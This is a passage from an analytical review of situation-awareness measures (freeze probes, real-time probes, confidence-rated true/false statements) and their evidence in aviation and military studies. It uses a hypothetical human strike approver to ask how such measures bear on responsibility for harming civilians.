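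| Level 2: Is the building beside the truck protected? | Right category | No (yes) | No (yes) | No (yes) |
| Level 3: If you consented now, would the truck reach the main street before impact? | Right category | No (no) | No (no) | No (no) |
| Level 3: How many people in the open would be in the blast area at impact? | Within one person | 2 (2) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |

The approver answers fifteen of the eighteen queries correctly, or 83 per cent, which suggests a well-informed person. Scoring by level gives six out of six at Level 1, three out of six at Level 2 and six out of six at Level 3, which points to a problem with comprehension. Only the breakdown by query shows that the approver was about to approve a strike beside a clinic without knowing that the building was a clinic. Another approver who knew about the clinic but placed the truck 60 metres from its true position at every freeze would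 also score 83 per cent, but that mistake would be harmless if the weapon took its coordinates from the console.

Endsley saw the same problem in cockpits. When she tested a three-dimensional display, pilots knew more about other aircraft's altitude and less about their range and direction. An average could have hidden this shift in attention and made the display look neutral.

The three wrong answers about the building should not count as three independent pieces of evidence, because the approver may have glanced at a flat roof once, at 14:00, and never reconsidered. The three correct answers about the main street may be even weaker evidence. An approver who assumed that a parked truck stays parked would give the same answers as one who had checked whether anyone was in the cab, and someone who tossed a coin each time would get all three right one time in eight.

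### Who decides what the approver should know

Whoever writes the queries decides what an approver ought to know. The goals come from interviews, so the queries depend on whom the analyst interviews. Officers who think the approver's job is to get through forty proposals before the targets move will describe different needs than a military lawyer would, and a list drawn only from the officers might not mention the building. An approver could then score 100 per cent without knowing about the clinic. The military that would have to defend the strike is also likely to commission the list.

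Tolerances are judgements of the same kind. Ten miles an hour is a small error in an aircraft's speed, but at 14:07 the approver expected three people in the blast area when there would have been four, and the table lists this answer as correct. That may be a reasonable allowance for someone estimating under pressure, but somebody had to decide to allow an error of one person.

Practical limits on scoring also shape the list. In one of Endsley's experiments, the simulator did not record the data needed to mark eleven of the 26 queries, and five more needed a subjective judgement, which left ten. Those ten covered items such as heading, airspeed, fuel and altitude. A simulator can record a truck's position as easily as altitude, but the designers of the exercise have to specify whether two reports are independent, or an expert has to judge it. A test that keeps only the questions a computer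 can mark will therefore tend to drop those that matter most to responsibility.

Even ground truth involves choices. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist, noted in the volume that Gilson and colleagues edited that altitude can mean height above the ground or above sea level, so a controller might be right in one sense and wrong in the other. The human factors researcher Richard Pew draws a distinction that matters more for approvers. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is the best anyone could reach with the information available, and actual awareness is what the person has. Charles Billings suggests in Garland and Endsley that when experts regularly fall short of what is attainable, the cause is their training or how the system presents information. When the attainable falls far short of the ideal, it is often because designers have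 not made the information available. At each freeze, testers should therefore record both the real situation and what the approver could have learned from the console. In the truck example, the map layer would have shown the clinic. If the clinic had opened last week and was not in any database, the approver's "no" would still be false but much easier to excuse.

Nobody has established how high a score has to be. Pew noted this in the early 1990s, and Endsley agreed. She thinks the level of situation awareness an operator needs depends on how much risk of error one is willing to accept. She also suggests it might be more useful to set a required level for each kind of information at each stage of a task. For approvers, that would mean a separate standard for the question about the building, because no number of correct answers about the truck's position makes up for failing to recognize a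 clinic.

### Whether the answers survive the freeze

Laboratory research gave psychologists reason to expect SAGAT to fail, because people who cannot rehearse something they have just learned tend to forget it within about thirty seconds, and a freeze lasts longer than that. Endsley therefore measured how quickly answers became inaccurate. Twelve former fighter pilots who worked for the aircraft maker Northrop, in two teams of six, flew fifteen simulated missions in which two aircraft tried to get past four. Each mission stopped at a random moment, and each pilot answered all the queries in random order, so every query came up early in some stops and late in others. Each query received about ninety answers.

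Endsley plotted the size of the errors against the time since the stop. The errors did not grow significantly for any of the ten queries she could score, even after five or six minutes. She thinks laboratory tasks are a poor guide here because they mostly use meaningless material, such as nonsense words, whereas an experienced pilot stores important information in long-term memory.

The result means only that answers five minutes into a freeze were about as good as answers when it began, which would also be true if the pilots had been badly informed all along. The pilots were answering queries for the whole stop, and Endsley warns that waiting or doing other work first might interfere with what they remember. Most of the ten queries were about Level 1 facts, so it is hard to say whether comprehension lasts as long.

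Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review for the US Air Force, raises a harder problem. He separates momentary awareness, what a person knows under the pressure of events, from reflective awareness, what they can work out with time to think. If Endsley's pilots answered from long-term memory, some may have been inferring the answer from experience after the question appeared. An approver who knows that new images usually arrive every ten minutes might say "about eight minutes" without having thought about the image's age before the screen went blank.

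R. M. Taylor and S. J. Selcon of the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine complained of a related circularity. They said researchers assume that situation awareness involves memory, measure it by testing recall, and then take good recall as a sign of good awareness.

Endsley's answer to Fracker is reasonable for cockpit design. A pilot who can instantly reconstruct a fact from experience can use it, so it makes little difference whether the fact was in mind a second earlier. Endsley also accepts guesses for this reason. But an investigator who wants to know whether the approver consented despite knowing that the image was old has to distinguish facts the approver already had in mind from facts worked out during the freeze. On Zimmerman's view, the second kind played no part in the decision.

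Testers can reduce this ambiguity by staging situations in which an operator who relied on experience would answer wrongly. If images usually arrive every ten minutes and the current one is twenty-five minutes old, an approver who answers "twenty-five" must have read the image's age.

### Whether stopping changes what people do

In another experiment, Endsley tested whether freezes disrupt the task. Twenty-five former fighter pilots, again at Northrop, flew the same kind of mission in five teams of six, with some pilots on more than one team. In ninety missions the simulation stopped one, two or three times, for half a minute, one minute or two minutes each time, and in thirty it never stopped. Neither the number of enemy aircraft that the team of two shot down nor its own losses differed significantly with the number or length of the stops. Some pilots resumed talking mid-sentence after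 a stop, and many could not remember afterwards whether there had been one.

Expecting a freeze may itself change how people behave. In a study Endsley reports in Garland and Endsley, six former fighter pilots each flew fifteen missions alone against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions, she told them there would be no freeze. In another third, she told them there might be one, and there was. In the rest, she gave the same warning but there was no freeze. The pilots shot down almost the same number of aircraft in each case. They died slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

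These experiments are reassuring, but freezes could still have an effect too small to detect with a few dozen missions in each condition. Endsley acknowledges this and advises testers to run some sessions without freezes as a check. She also warns against inferring awareness from performance, so unchanged kills and losses are weak evidence that the freezes left awareness unchanged.

Fracker thinks probes may well change the awareness they measure, because a probe signals that an item is worth attending to and implies a penalty for missing it. In the truck example, a more suspicious approver might have switched on the map layer after the question at 14:02, found the clinic and answered correctly at 14:05 and 14:07. The tester would record that the approver knew about the clinic for most of the session, though without the question the approver might never have found out about it.

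Endsley defends SAGAT by arguing that its queries cover almost everything an operator would normally attend to, so nobody can prepare for all of them. This argument is stronger with 26 queries than with six, and stronger still when the computer draws a random few each time. But broad coverage is better at preventing participants from gaming one test than at preventing them from learning what testers care about. Approvers who are asked about protected buildings in every exercise will probably start looking for those buildings. That makes the exercises good training, but testers couldn't assume that approvers who had never taken part would do as well.

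Fracker's remedy is to end the session at the first freeze and never use that person again. He doubts that this is practical when pilots are scarce and researchers need a lot of data. A military could still do it for a few important queries. It could show each of sixty approvers the truck proposal once, stop at a random moment, and ask about the building before anything else. Because no earlier question would have alerted them, the military would learn what proportion of them knew about the clinic, but very little about any one of them.

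### What a score shows about one person

Reliability, the extent to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, matters less for comparing consoles than for judging a person. A noisy measure can show that a new console is better, because the noise averages out over many people. Fracker defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than random error. He measured it by having people without pilot training do a combat-like task on a screen on consecutive days. Now and then the task froze and one aircraft disappeared. Participants had to say either where it had been or whether it was friendly, enemy or neutral.

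The correlation between the two days was 0.13 for locations and 0.49 for identities. By Fracker's definition, about 87 per cent of the variation in location scores was therefore noise. He suspects that participants improved with practice at different rates, and that he measured location error more finely than people think about location. Scoring with a tolerance band might have helped with the second problem. Endsley has reported high reliability for SAGAT, but from only four people tested in two sets of trials.

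The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises as testers add comparable sessions. By this formula, the identity scores would need about nine or ten sessions like Fracker's to reach a reliability of 0.9, a common benchmark for decisions about individuals, and the location scores would need about sixty.

This makes it harder to act on the advice to score each query separately. Fracker recommends adding scores together and is wary of profiles that compare a person's scores on different kinds of fact. If both scores reflect the same underlying ability, subtracting one from the other leaves mostly random error. So scoring each query separately is the right way to find out that an approver missed the clinic on this occasion, but three freezes can't establish that the approver is generally worse at noticing protected buildings than at tracking trucks.

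Fracker's accuracy scores also had almost no relationship with how often participants shot down the enemy aircraft they engaged. Identifying aircraft faster was modestly related to more kills, and real-time probes make use of response time. Accuracy did fall when he added more threatening aircraft, as it should if the probes measure awareness. Endsley reports that in one of her own studies SAGAT scores did predict how well pilots fought.

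Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated air combat, which is a different job from approving strikes at a console. After friendly-fire deaths in the Iraq war, including those of two Royal Air Force airmen shot down by an American Patriot missile, Salmon et al. reviewed the available techniques for command-and-control work in *Situation awareness measurement* and concluded that no valid and reliable one had yet emerged. Researchers have since tried freeze probes with soldiers and command teams.

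### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Skilled people often respond to things they couldn't report. Endsley accepts that an expert may process information so automatically that it never enters awareness, but she cites research suggesting that people retain it anyway. She thinks that a scale or a list of categories should help them report it, though she concedes that a freeze may not reveal everything an operator knows. An experienced approver who slows down whenever an image looks stale might still give the wrong age for it when asked.

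Fracker describes measures that avoid the problem by testing whether an event affects what people do. For instance, a tester could check whether approvers take longer over proposals with old images. This would pick up knowledge that approvers can't state, but it is ambiguous evidence for blame. On a view that requires conscious awareness, an approver who hesitated without thinking about the image did not know that it was old.

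Queries are also limited to what their writers anticipate. When Nick Ellison held his squad's fire in Kirkuk, he relied on the panic in one man's face, and an analyst would probably not have written a query about that. A broader query, such as "What are the men in the car trying to do?", would have come closer, because Ellison's decision depended on their goal. But Fracker doubts that freeze probes can do much to show whether people understand an opponent's goals. He thinks they are good at finding out whether people know the state of things at a given moment, such as where an aircraft is.

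### What an answer shows about responsibility

Within these limits, a freeze probe, unlike a log entry, can provide evidence of what the approver knew just before pressing the button. If the simulation stops then and the approver says that the building is a clinic, they knew it at that moment or could at least have recalled it, and no later explanation can have contaminated the answer. If they say it is a warehouse, that is good evidence that they did not know, and the tester can then check whether the map layer was available.

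It is harder to tell how sure the approver was. Taylor and Selcon note that good situation awareness seems to include knowing what one doesn't know. SAGAT encourages guessing and scores a guess like any other answer, so an approver who answers "no" without any doubt gets the same score as one who answers "no" while thinking the building might well be a clinic. The difference matters a great deal to Guerrero, and to any law that punishes recklessness, since whether the person noticed a risk is central to both. A tester could easily ask for a confidence rating with each answer.

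Blank screens also make it impossible to see whether an approver knows where to look. An approver who reads the image's age off the screen just before every decision may not memorize it, and will answer wrongly if the freeze comes a moment too early. Another may remember the age and answer correctly without knowing how to request a newer image. Kip Smith and Peter Hancock see awareness as part of a continuing cycle of knowledge and action, which a freeze stops. Negligence often depends on whether the approver would have looked, and testers can learn more about that by leaving the displays on.

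A correct answer also doesn't show how much weight the approver gave to a fact. Two approvers might both expect four people in the blast area, but one has spent the last minute wondering whether the truck is worth it, while the other treats four as a number to enter in a field. They would get the same SAGAT score unless the tester also asked them what they were going to do and why. Similarly, an approver who answers that the building is protected may know only that it has a red outline on the map. The tester would have to talk to them to find out whether they have grasped that there are patients inside and that this is a reason not to fire.

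## Real-time probes, which question the operator while the task runs

With a real-time probe, the tester leaves the displays on and asks a question while the task continues and new proposals arrive. The best-known version is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso, a psychologist then at the University of Oklahoma, and his colleagues used in a 1995 study of chess players. Their questions resembled those in SAGAT, but the players could see the board while they answered. Someone who can look up the answer will usually get it right, so the main score in SPAM is how long the answer takes.

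### From the signal to the answer

A tester prepares queries for SPAM much as for SAGAT. During the task, a signal such as a ringing phone or an on-screen message alerts the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when they have a moment. The tester records the time between signal and acceptance as a sign of workload, since busy operators tend to take longer. The tester then asks the question and starts a second timer. The operator answers from memory or by looking at the displays, and the tester notes whether the answer was right and how long it took. The tester times the two intervals separately to try to keep the operator's workload out of the measure of awareness.

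*Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, used a telephone as the signal. Air traffic controllers knew that every call would come over one line and that some callers would be experimenters. They took almost ten seconds to pick up and about four more to answer the question.

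Suppose the military that staged the truck strike runs it again with SPAM. At 14:05:00 the console chimes, and ten seconds later the approver accepts the question. The tester asks, "Is the building beside the truck protected?" The approver has not thought about the building, but switches on the map layer, sees the clinic and says "yes" after seven seconds. The tester records a correct answer. If the tester had blanked the screens at 14:05:00 and asked the same question, the approver would have answered it wrong.

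### Holding a fact and knowing where to find it

Durso and colleagues defend SPAM by arguing that awareness sometimes means knowing where to look. A controller doesn't need to memorise an aircraft's call sign, but does need to find it quickly when it is time to speak to the pilot. They point out that controllers are sometimes surprisingly poor at SAGAT questions about information that is normally on their screens, and it would be odd to conclude from this that experienced controllers don't know what is going on. SPAM gives operators credit for being able to produce a fact, even if they don't hold it in memory as SAGAT requires.

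Those are different states of mind, and responsibility can depend on either. The table shows how four approvers might answer the question about the clinic under each method.

| Before the question, the approver | Answer with screens blank | Answer with screens on |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the clinic on the map layer and remembered it | Yes | Yes, in 2 seconds |
| Never checked, but knows where the map layer is | No | Yes, in 7 seconds |
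| Never checked, and doesn't know that the layer exists | No | No, after 20 seconds of searching |
| Checked the layer, which did not yet list the clinic | No | No, in 2 seconds |

The freeze probe identifies the approver who remembered the clinic, which a prosecutor would need for a charge that requires knowledge. It does not distinguish between the other three, although only one of them ignored a check that they knew how to make. The real-time probe shows that this approver could have found the clinic in seven seconds, which is relevant to whether they did everything feasible to verify the target and whether Sher and Clarke would say they could have known better. The real-time probe can also help the approver who had never heard of the map layer, since whoever trained them may be responsible for that failure.

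But the probe shows what people can find when asked to look. The approver who found the clinic at 14:05 might otherwise have consented without opening the map layer, and we can't find out because the question was asked. Freeze probes can also prompt people to look, as Fracker warned, but with SPAM operators may learn the answer while they are being questioned.

Answer times are also ambiguous. An approver who answers in two seconds might have remembered the clinic, or might have glanced at a layer that was already on. A screen recording would help with slow answers, because it would show whether the approver switched the layer on after the question.

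Answer times are more useful than percentages of correct answers for working out whether an approver had time to check. If each of the six facts takes about seven seconds to find, checking them all takes 42 seconds, and checking forty proposals takes 28 minutes. A military that gives its approvers twenty seconds per proposal cannot reasonably expect them to have checked everything, even if their job requires it. This estimate is crude, since approvers might find several facts at a glance, but SPAM gives testers the times they need to make it.

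### What controllers knew about the present and the future

The FAA study tested whether awareness scores predict how well people do their jobs. The participants were twelve instructors, all fully qualified controllers, averaging almost nineteen years in air traffic control. Each handled five half-hour simulations of traffic in a fictitious airspace. In one they answered SPAM questions, in another SAGAT questions, and in a third they rated their own awareness on a questionnaire. The SPAM and SAGAT sessions each had six questions, three about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three about the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict.

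Durso and colleagues measured performance in two ways. An expert watched each session and rated the controller on the FAA's standard training form. The expert also counted the control actions the controller still had to perform when the simulation ended, where a lower count was a sign of more efficient work. The two measures hardly agreed, with correlations ranging from −0.47 to +0.14 in the four simulations that had both.

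With SPAM, controllers who answered more questions about the present correctly got better marks from the expert. These answers and the controllers' ratings of how mentally demanding the session was together accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in marks. Controllers who answered questions about the future faster left fewer actions unfinished, but their speed accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in unfinished actions, and the relationship was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

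On SAGAT, controllers who got more questions about the future right left fewer actions unfinished, but those who got more questions about the present right left more. Four controllers who did well on the present and badly on the future had an average of 24 actions left, compared with eight for the two who did the reverse. Controllers who rated their understanding of the situation higher on the questionnaire also left more actions unfinished. Doing better on SPAM questions about the present was not associated with leaving more unfinished. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers may attend to the present at the expense of the future, and warn that a test with questions only about the present could rank people in the wrong order.

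With twelve participants, this is more a hypothesis than a finding. The researchers also let a computer choose which scores to include in each prediction, using a lenient threshold, and this procedure easily fits chance patterns. Still, the difference between questions about the present and the future also appeared among the chess players. Questions about the current position separated good players from novices, but only questions about how the game would develop separated masters from intermediate players.

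This is another reason to score an approver's projection separately. However, the count of unfinished actions would be a bad measure of an approver's performance. A controller's job includes clearing traffic quickly, but an approver who stops to check the building will have more proposals waiting at the end of the session and may do the job better by checking. If so, the "present-focused" style that looked inefficient in Oklahoma might be the right one for a military approver, at least until they have identified the target.

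The experiment also gives a reason to interpret acceptance times with care. In two of the simulations, actors playing pilots and colleagues made deliberate mistakes, such as reading an instruction back wrongly, and the controllers noticed about half of them. Controllers who took longer to answer the phone in the SPAM session had caught more of these mistakes when working with a colleague in an earlier session. Durso and colleagues suggest that these controllers were more reluctant to take their attention off the traffic. So an approver who lets the signal ring for fifteen seconds may be overloaded or may be concentrating on the situation. If the approver later says that they had no time to think, a slow acceptance would support that excuse only if it came from overload.

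### True or false, and how sure

The Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA), which researchers in Britain presented in 2000, records how sure operators are of their answers, which SPAM and SAGAT, as testers usually run them, do not. Operators judge statements about the situation true or false and rate their confidence in each judgement. McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, applies signal detection theory to the answers. This theory measures separately how well a person can tell a signal from noise and how ready they are to report one. Some reviewers class QUASA as a variant of SAGAT, and testers can present the statements during a pause or while the task runs.

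In the truck example, one statement might be "Two independent sources identify the truck as military", which is false. A true statement that the approver accepts is a hit, and a false one that they accept is a false alarm. Suppose an approver judges twenty statements, half of them true, and accepts eight of the true ones and three of the false ones. The hit rate is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3. The theory measures the ability to tell true from false as d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

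d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Since z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.3) is −0.524, d′ is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. Someone who couldn't tell true statements from false ones would accept both equally often and have a d′ of zero.

Another approver could accept 95 per cent of the true statements and 61 per cent of the false ones and also have a d′ of 1.37. The two approvers are equally good at telling true from false, but the second is much more willing to say "true". A military that employs approvers to catch wrong labels would prefer the one who is harder to convince. QUASA therefore also measures bias, the tendency to accept or reject statements when unsure. According to *Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007), McGuinness left open whether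 this tendency is a lasting trait, a response to the situation, or a product of the method.

Twenty statements are too few to judge one person. With ten true and ten false statements, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a d′ of 1.37 runs from about 0.2 to about 2.6, so the person's ability to tell true from false could be anywhere from almost none to very good.

Thomas and colleagues used a version of QUASA in a peace-enforcement exercise that the US Army Research Laboratory and the Singapore Armed Forces ran in October 2006. Officers played a coalition headquarters and two brigades. In one run they had basic tools such as email and text chat, and in the other they also had video conferencing, shared maps and whiteboards. Participants judged whether 24 statements about the situation and what the commander wanted were true, eight at the start, eight in the middle and eight at the end,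 and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. One true statement was that sharing information with aid organisations fitted the commander's intent to avoid civilian casualties.

The researchers expected the better tools to help, but average d′ was 1.35 in the run with basic tools and 0.49 in the run with the full set. For someone with no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to judging about 75 per cent and about 60 per cent of statements correctly. Yet participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the runs.

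This doesn't show that the tools did harm. The two runs had almost entirely different participants, and about two-thirds of the first group had served in similar operations, compared with fewer than one in five of the second. The commanders also led differently, and the researchers wrote many of the statements during each run, so one set may have been harder. Thomas and colleagues take the similar confidence ratings as a sign that the statements were about equally difficult, but the ratings would also be similar if the second group did not realise how little it knew.

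Confidence ratings are more informative when testers can check them against results. People are well calibrated if they are right as often as their confidence implies, so someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of twenty answers should get about eighteen right. An approver who gets only twelve right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The Brier score, a common measure of probability judgements, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. This approver scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, while someone who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. Testers can check calibration only if approvers state a percentage, because a 6 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to a particular success rate.

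### An honest mistake or a risk taken

A confidence rating can distinguish between two approvers who both wrongly say that the building beside the truck is not protected and then consent to the strike. An approver who is 95 per cent sure has made an honest mistake, though perhaps a careless one. If the other is only 55 per cent sure, they think there is a 45 per cent chance that the strike will hit a protected building, and they go ahead anyway. This kind of risk-taking matters to Guerrero and in laws against recklessness.

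Leaving the displays on makes this evidence stronger. If the approver says "not protected, 55 per cent" without opening a map layer that they know about, the tester has watched someone acknowledge a serious doubt and decline a seven-second check. That conclusion would be harder to draw from a freeze, because the approver could not have checked. But with any probe, the approver may have begun to doubt only when the tester asked.

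An overconfident approver, who is right only 60 per cent of the time when 90 per cent sure, may sincerely have seen almost no risk, so their mistake is no more reckless than any other. But a military that has measured this and keeps them in the job knows they are overconfident when they don't. If it warns them and they ignore the warning, that is the kind of earlier fault that makes later ignorance culpable. Approvers who know that a court may see their ratings also have a reason to overstate their confidence, because "95 per cent sure" sounds like an honest mistake. Testers can discourage this with a penalty such as the Brier score, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really think, but it won't work if approvers care more about the court than about the test.

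### Comparing SAGAT and SPAM

The largest comparison of freeze and real-time probes is Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies (online 2019, print 2021), though one of the two methods she compared, SAGAT, is her own. She reports that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. They may not predict it strongly, however. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

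The two methods differed more in what Endsley calls sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference the researchers had reason to expect, such as one between an old display and a better one. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and its sensitivity did not depend on the field or the participants' experience. SPAM detected it in 64 per cent of studies. Some researchers had departed from Endsley's instructions for SAGAT by asking questions only at the end, adding all the answers into one score, or stopping the task only once or twice. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, separate scores for each level or query, and enough participants, its sensitivity was 94 per cent. QUASA detected the expected difference in four of six studies.

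The 94 per cent figure describes how often groups differed as expected, not the chance that a SAGAT answer is right about one approver. Suppose a tester compares two consoles with 30 approvers on each, and 18 give the image's age correctly on the old console and 27 on the new one. The difference is significant, so the study counts as a success for the measure, even if several of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

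The percentages also don't include a false-alarm rate, which is how often a measure finds a difference between two displays that are equally good. A measure that found differences everywhere would score 100 per cent. The percentages depend, too, on the researchers' expectations being right. If researchers expect a new display to be better and it isn't, a measure that correctly finds no difference counts as a failure.

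SPAM's figure may be lower partly because of what it measures. If people remember less with a new display but can find things just as quickly, SAGAT will show a difference and SPAM won't, and both results will be accurate. Comparing SAGAT's 94 per cent with SPAM's 64 is also not quite fair, because the 94 per cent covers only studies with enough participants, and that restriction would probably raise the figure for any measure. SAGAT's 85.5 per cent across all studies is a better comparison, and it is still higher than SPAM's.

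Endsley objects to SPAM partly because it interrupts the operator. Of the fifteen studies that checked whether SPAM interfered with the task, six found that it made performance or workload worse, while none of the eleven that checked SAGAT found this for SAGAT. If the methods were equally disruptive, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. The studies are few, and one in the construction industry found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. But the result is plausible, since operators are still responsible for the task while they answer SPAM's questions.

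She also notes that SPAM scores correlate with workload, although the separate timer for acceptance is supposed to prevent this, and that operators can postpone questions until they are less busy. Postponement is a serious problem with approvers. If the signal sounds at 14:06:55 and the approver accepts the question ten seconds later, they may already have consented, and the answer will describe what they knew or could find after the decision. Approvers are also most likely to give uninformed consent when they are too busy to take a question. A tester can reduce the problem by recording every signal, including ignored ones, and by setting a time limit for accepting. Freeze probes don't have this problem, because the tester chooses the moment.

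The main published criticism of the meta-analysis concerns how it handled performance. Endsley used statistical significance to score published results and to choose which to include. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) argue in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that selecting results this way exaggerates effect sizes and makes claims harder to falsify. Suppose the true correlation between awareness scores and performance is 0.3, and many teams each test twenty people. A correlation from twenty people has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. About one team in four would reach that threshold, and their correlations would average about 0.55.

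The same filter can hide differences between methods. If another measure's true correlation with performance were only 0.1, far fewer teams would find a significant positive result, but those that did would report an average correlation of about 0.52. After filtering, a measure three times as strong as another would look almost the same. Endsley's finding that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well is therefore weaker evidence than the number of studies, 243, suggests. Bakdash and colleagues criticize the link with performance, but the sensitivity figures are also counts of results that came out as expected.

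Anyone using SPAM to judge a named approver would also need to know whether the same person gives similar answer times on different days. Fracker found that some of his freeze-probe scores were mostly noise when checked for this kind of consistency. Reviews of the research give no reliability figures for real-time probes, so a military would have to measure reliability with its own approvers before treating a slow answer as a sign that someone had lost track of the situation.

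## Experiments with soldiers and command teams

An approver's job is more like a commander's than a pilot's or an air traffic controller's, since approvers and commanders both have to work out what is happening using information from other people and machines. In four studies, researchers questioned people who were planning an operation in a town, leading a platoon through a town, coordinating rescues, or leading a squad using a map on a phone.

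### Three measures of the same commander

Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, tested whether different measures agree about the same person. Their participants were twenty undergraduates, not soldiers. Each played the commander of an operation in a town, represented by the Brunel University campus. Reports from simulated agents in the field appeared on a wall of screens at set times. The commander used them to mark tall buildings, routes, sensitive areas and hostile areas on a map, as well as events such as a sniper, a bomb and a fire. The researchers scored each map against an expert's version, which had 25 markers.

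The researchers measured each commander's awareness in three ways. During the task, they used freeze probes, with 24 questions in all, such as where the schools were and where it would be hardest to evacuate civilians. Afterwards, the commanders filled in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire in which people rate, for example, how complex and how familiar the situation was. The researchers then interviewed them about their decisions, turned keywords from the answers into a network of linked ideas, and compared it with an expert's network.

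Only the freeze-probe scores correlated with the accuracy of the maps, at 0.66 for the total score and 0.69 for the comprehension questions alone. The three measures did not correlate significantly with each other, and Salmon and colleagues conclude that they were measuring different things. This is plausible, because the freeze probes were about buildings, platoons and routes, whereas the questionnaire had no items about anything on the map. An approver could sincerely rate the truck strike as simple and familiar without knowing that the building was a clinic.

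Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest connection, though, since a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.4 between two of the measures more often than not. The earlier comparisons that Salmon and colleagues review are mixed. Among fighter pilots, freeze-probe scores and self-ratings were unrelated. Among air traffic controllers, those who did better on comprehension and projection questions tended to rate their own understanding lower. In a simulator of a North American air defence centre, freeze probes and real-time probes agreed. So there is some evidence that the methods that check answers against facts measure the same thing, but little evidence that self-ratings measure it too.

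The correlation of 0.66 is also weaker support for freeze probes than it looks. With twenty people, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.85. More importantly, the commanders never had to choose a course of action. Marking up a map tests whether someone knows what is where, and the probes covered many of the same things, so the result may show only that two tests of similar knowledge agree. Projection contributed little to the correlation, because nobody scored more than one point on the projection questions.

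The commanders marked 85 per cent of the map correctly on average with the screens in view, but answered only 47 per cent of the questions with the screens blank. The gap is difficult to interpret because the two tasks were not equally hard, but it fits the argument by Durso and his colleagues that people can work well with information they don't hold in memory.

### What changes with experience

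*Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises* (Strater, Endsley and colleagues, 2001) reports a US Army study of seven lieutenants who had never led a platoon and seven captains who had. The officers took turns leading a platoon through a virtual European town on a large screen at Fort Benning, Georgia, while other people played the squad leaders and the commanding officer.

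The researchers had interviewed six infantry experts and written 21 queries, 13 of which the simulation could support. They stopped each of two missions, an assault and a defence, three times. At every stop, the officer had up to four minutes to place friendly troops, enemies and civilians on a map and then answer questions, such as which enemy position was strongest, how many casualties the platoon had suffered, and what civilians would do in the next five minutes.

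The total score did not distinguish the captains from the lieutenants, but some of the individual queries did. The captains were better at placing the enemy and their own troops on the map, and at identifying the strongest enemy position and the most dangerous threat. The lieutenants were better at identifying the strongest friendly position. Strater and colleagues suggest that, with experience, leaders shift their attention from their own side to the enemy.

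If approvers change in a similar way, a newcomer might know where friendly troops are and how many proposals are waiting, but know less about the people near the truck. Nobody has shown this for approvers, and the evidence for officers is thin. The researchers compared the two groups on sixteen scores, counting the map as four. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference, and they found five. Some of the five are probably real, but it is hard to say which. Scoring enemy positions also required some latitude, because the simulation contained no enemy troops and officers saw and heard only the effects of enemy actions.

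Accuracy fell after the first stop on three queries, about what the enemy would do next, what civilians would do next, and whether the enemy knew where the platoon was. Strater and colleagues think this may be because the pre-mission briefing went out of date. An approver who starts a shift with a good briefing on where civilians are could lose track of them in the same way. But different things happened at each stop, so the later queries may have been harder.

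The officers' ratings of their own awareness did not differ with experience. An observer rated the captains higher on some behaviours, but the observer knew which officers were captains. The two sets of ratings significantly predicted freeze-probe scores for only five queries. As in the Brunel experiment, people's ratings of their own awareness had little relation to what they knew.

The report leaves the connection between awareness and decisions to a companion report. *Training and assessing complex decision-making in a virtual environment* (Pleban, Matthews and colleagues, 2002) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with seven experienced and seven inexperienced platoon leaders. It found that both groups made better decisions over the four missions. The officers received feedback after each mission, so they may have learned what the assessors wanted without becoming more aware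 of what was happening around them.

### A map on a phone

How much commanders know also depends on their equipment. In *Measuring Situational Awareness at the Small Unit Tactical Level*, Bew, Baker and colleagues tested Nett Warrior, a system worn by American soldiers that shows them a live picture of the battlefield on a phone. Eleven groups of three US Military Academy cadets played the same virtual mission twice, once with the phone and once without, in random order. Their squad moved through a town gathering information until a civilian told them about a hostage, whom they then had to try to rescue.

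Bew and colleagues adapted SAGAT into the Tactical Situational Awareness Test. They paused the mission when the squad crossed lines on the map that the cadets did not know about, and each time asked the same kinds of questions about the cadets' location, the units around them, their physical condition and their understanding of the mission. They also asked questions before and after the mission. Scores were on average 4.58 points higher with the phone (95 per cent confidence interval 3.58 to 5.59). The researchers conclude that Nett Warrior increases situation awareness and that their test can measure it.

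A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but it is unclear what the researchers compared. Their figures imply 24 pairs of scores, which matches neither the eleven groups nor the 33 cadets. They also describe pausing the mission but don't mention blanking the phone. If cadets could look at it during the questions, some may have read the answers from it, in which case the higher scores would show only that the phone displayed the information they were asked for.

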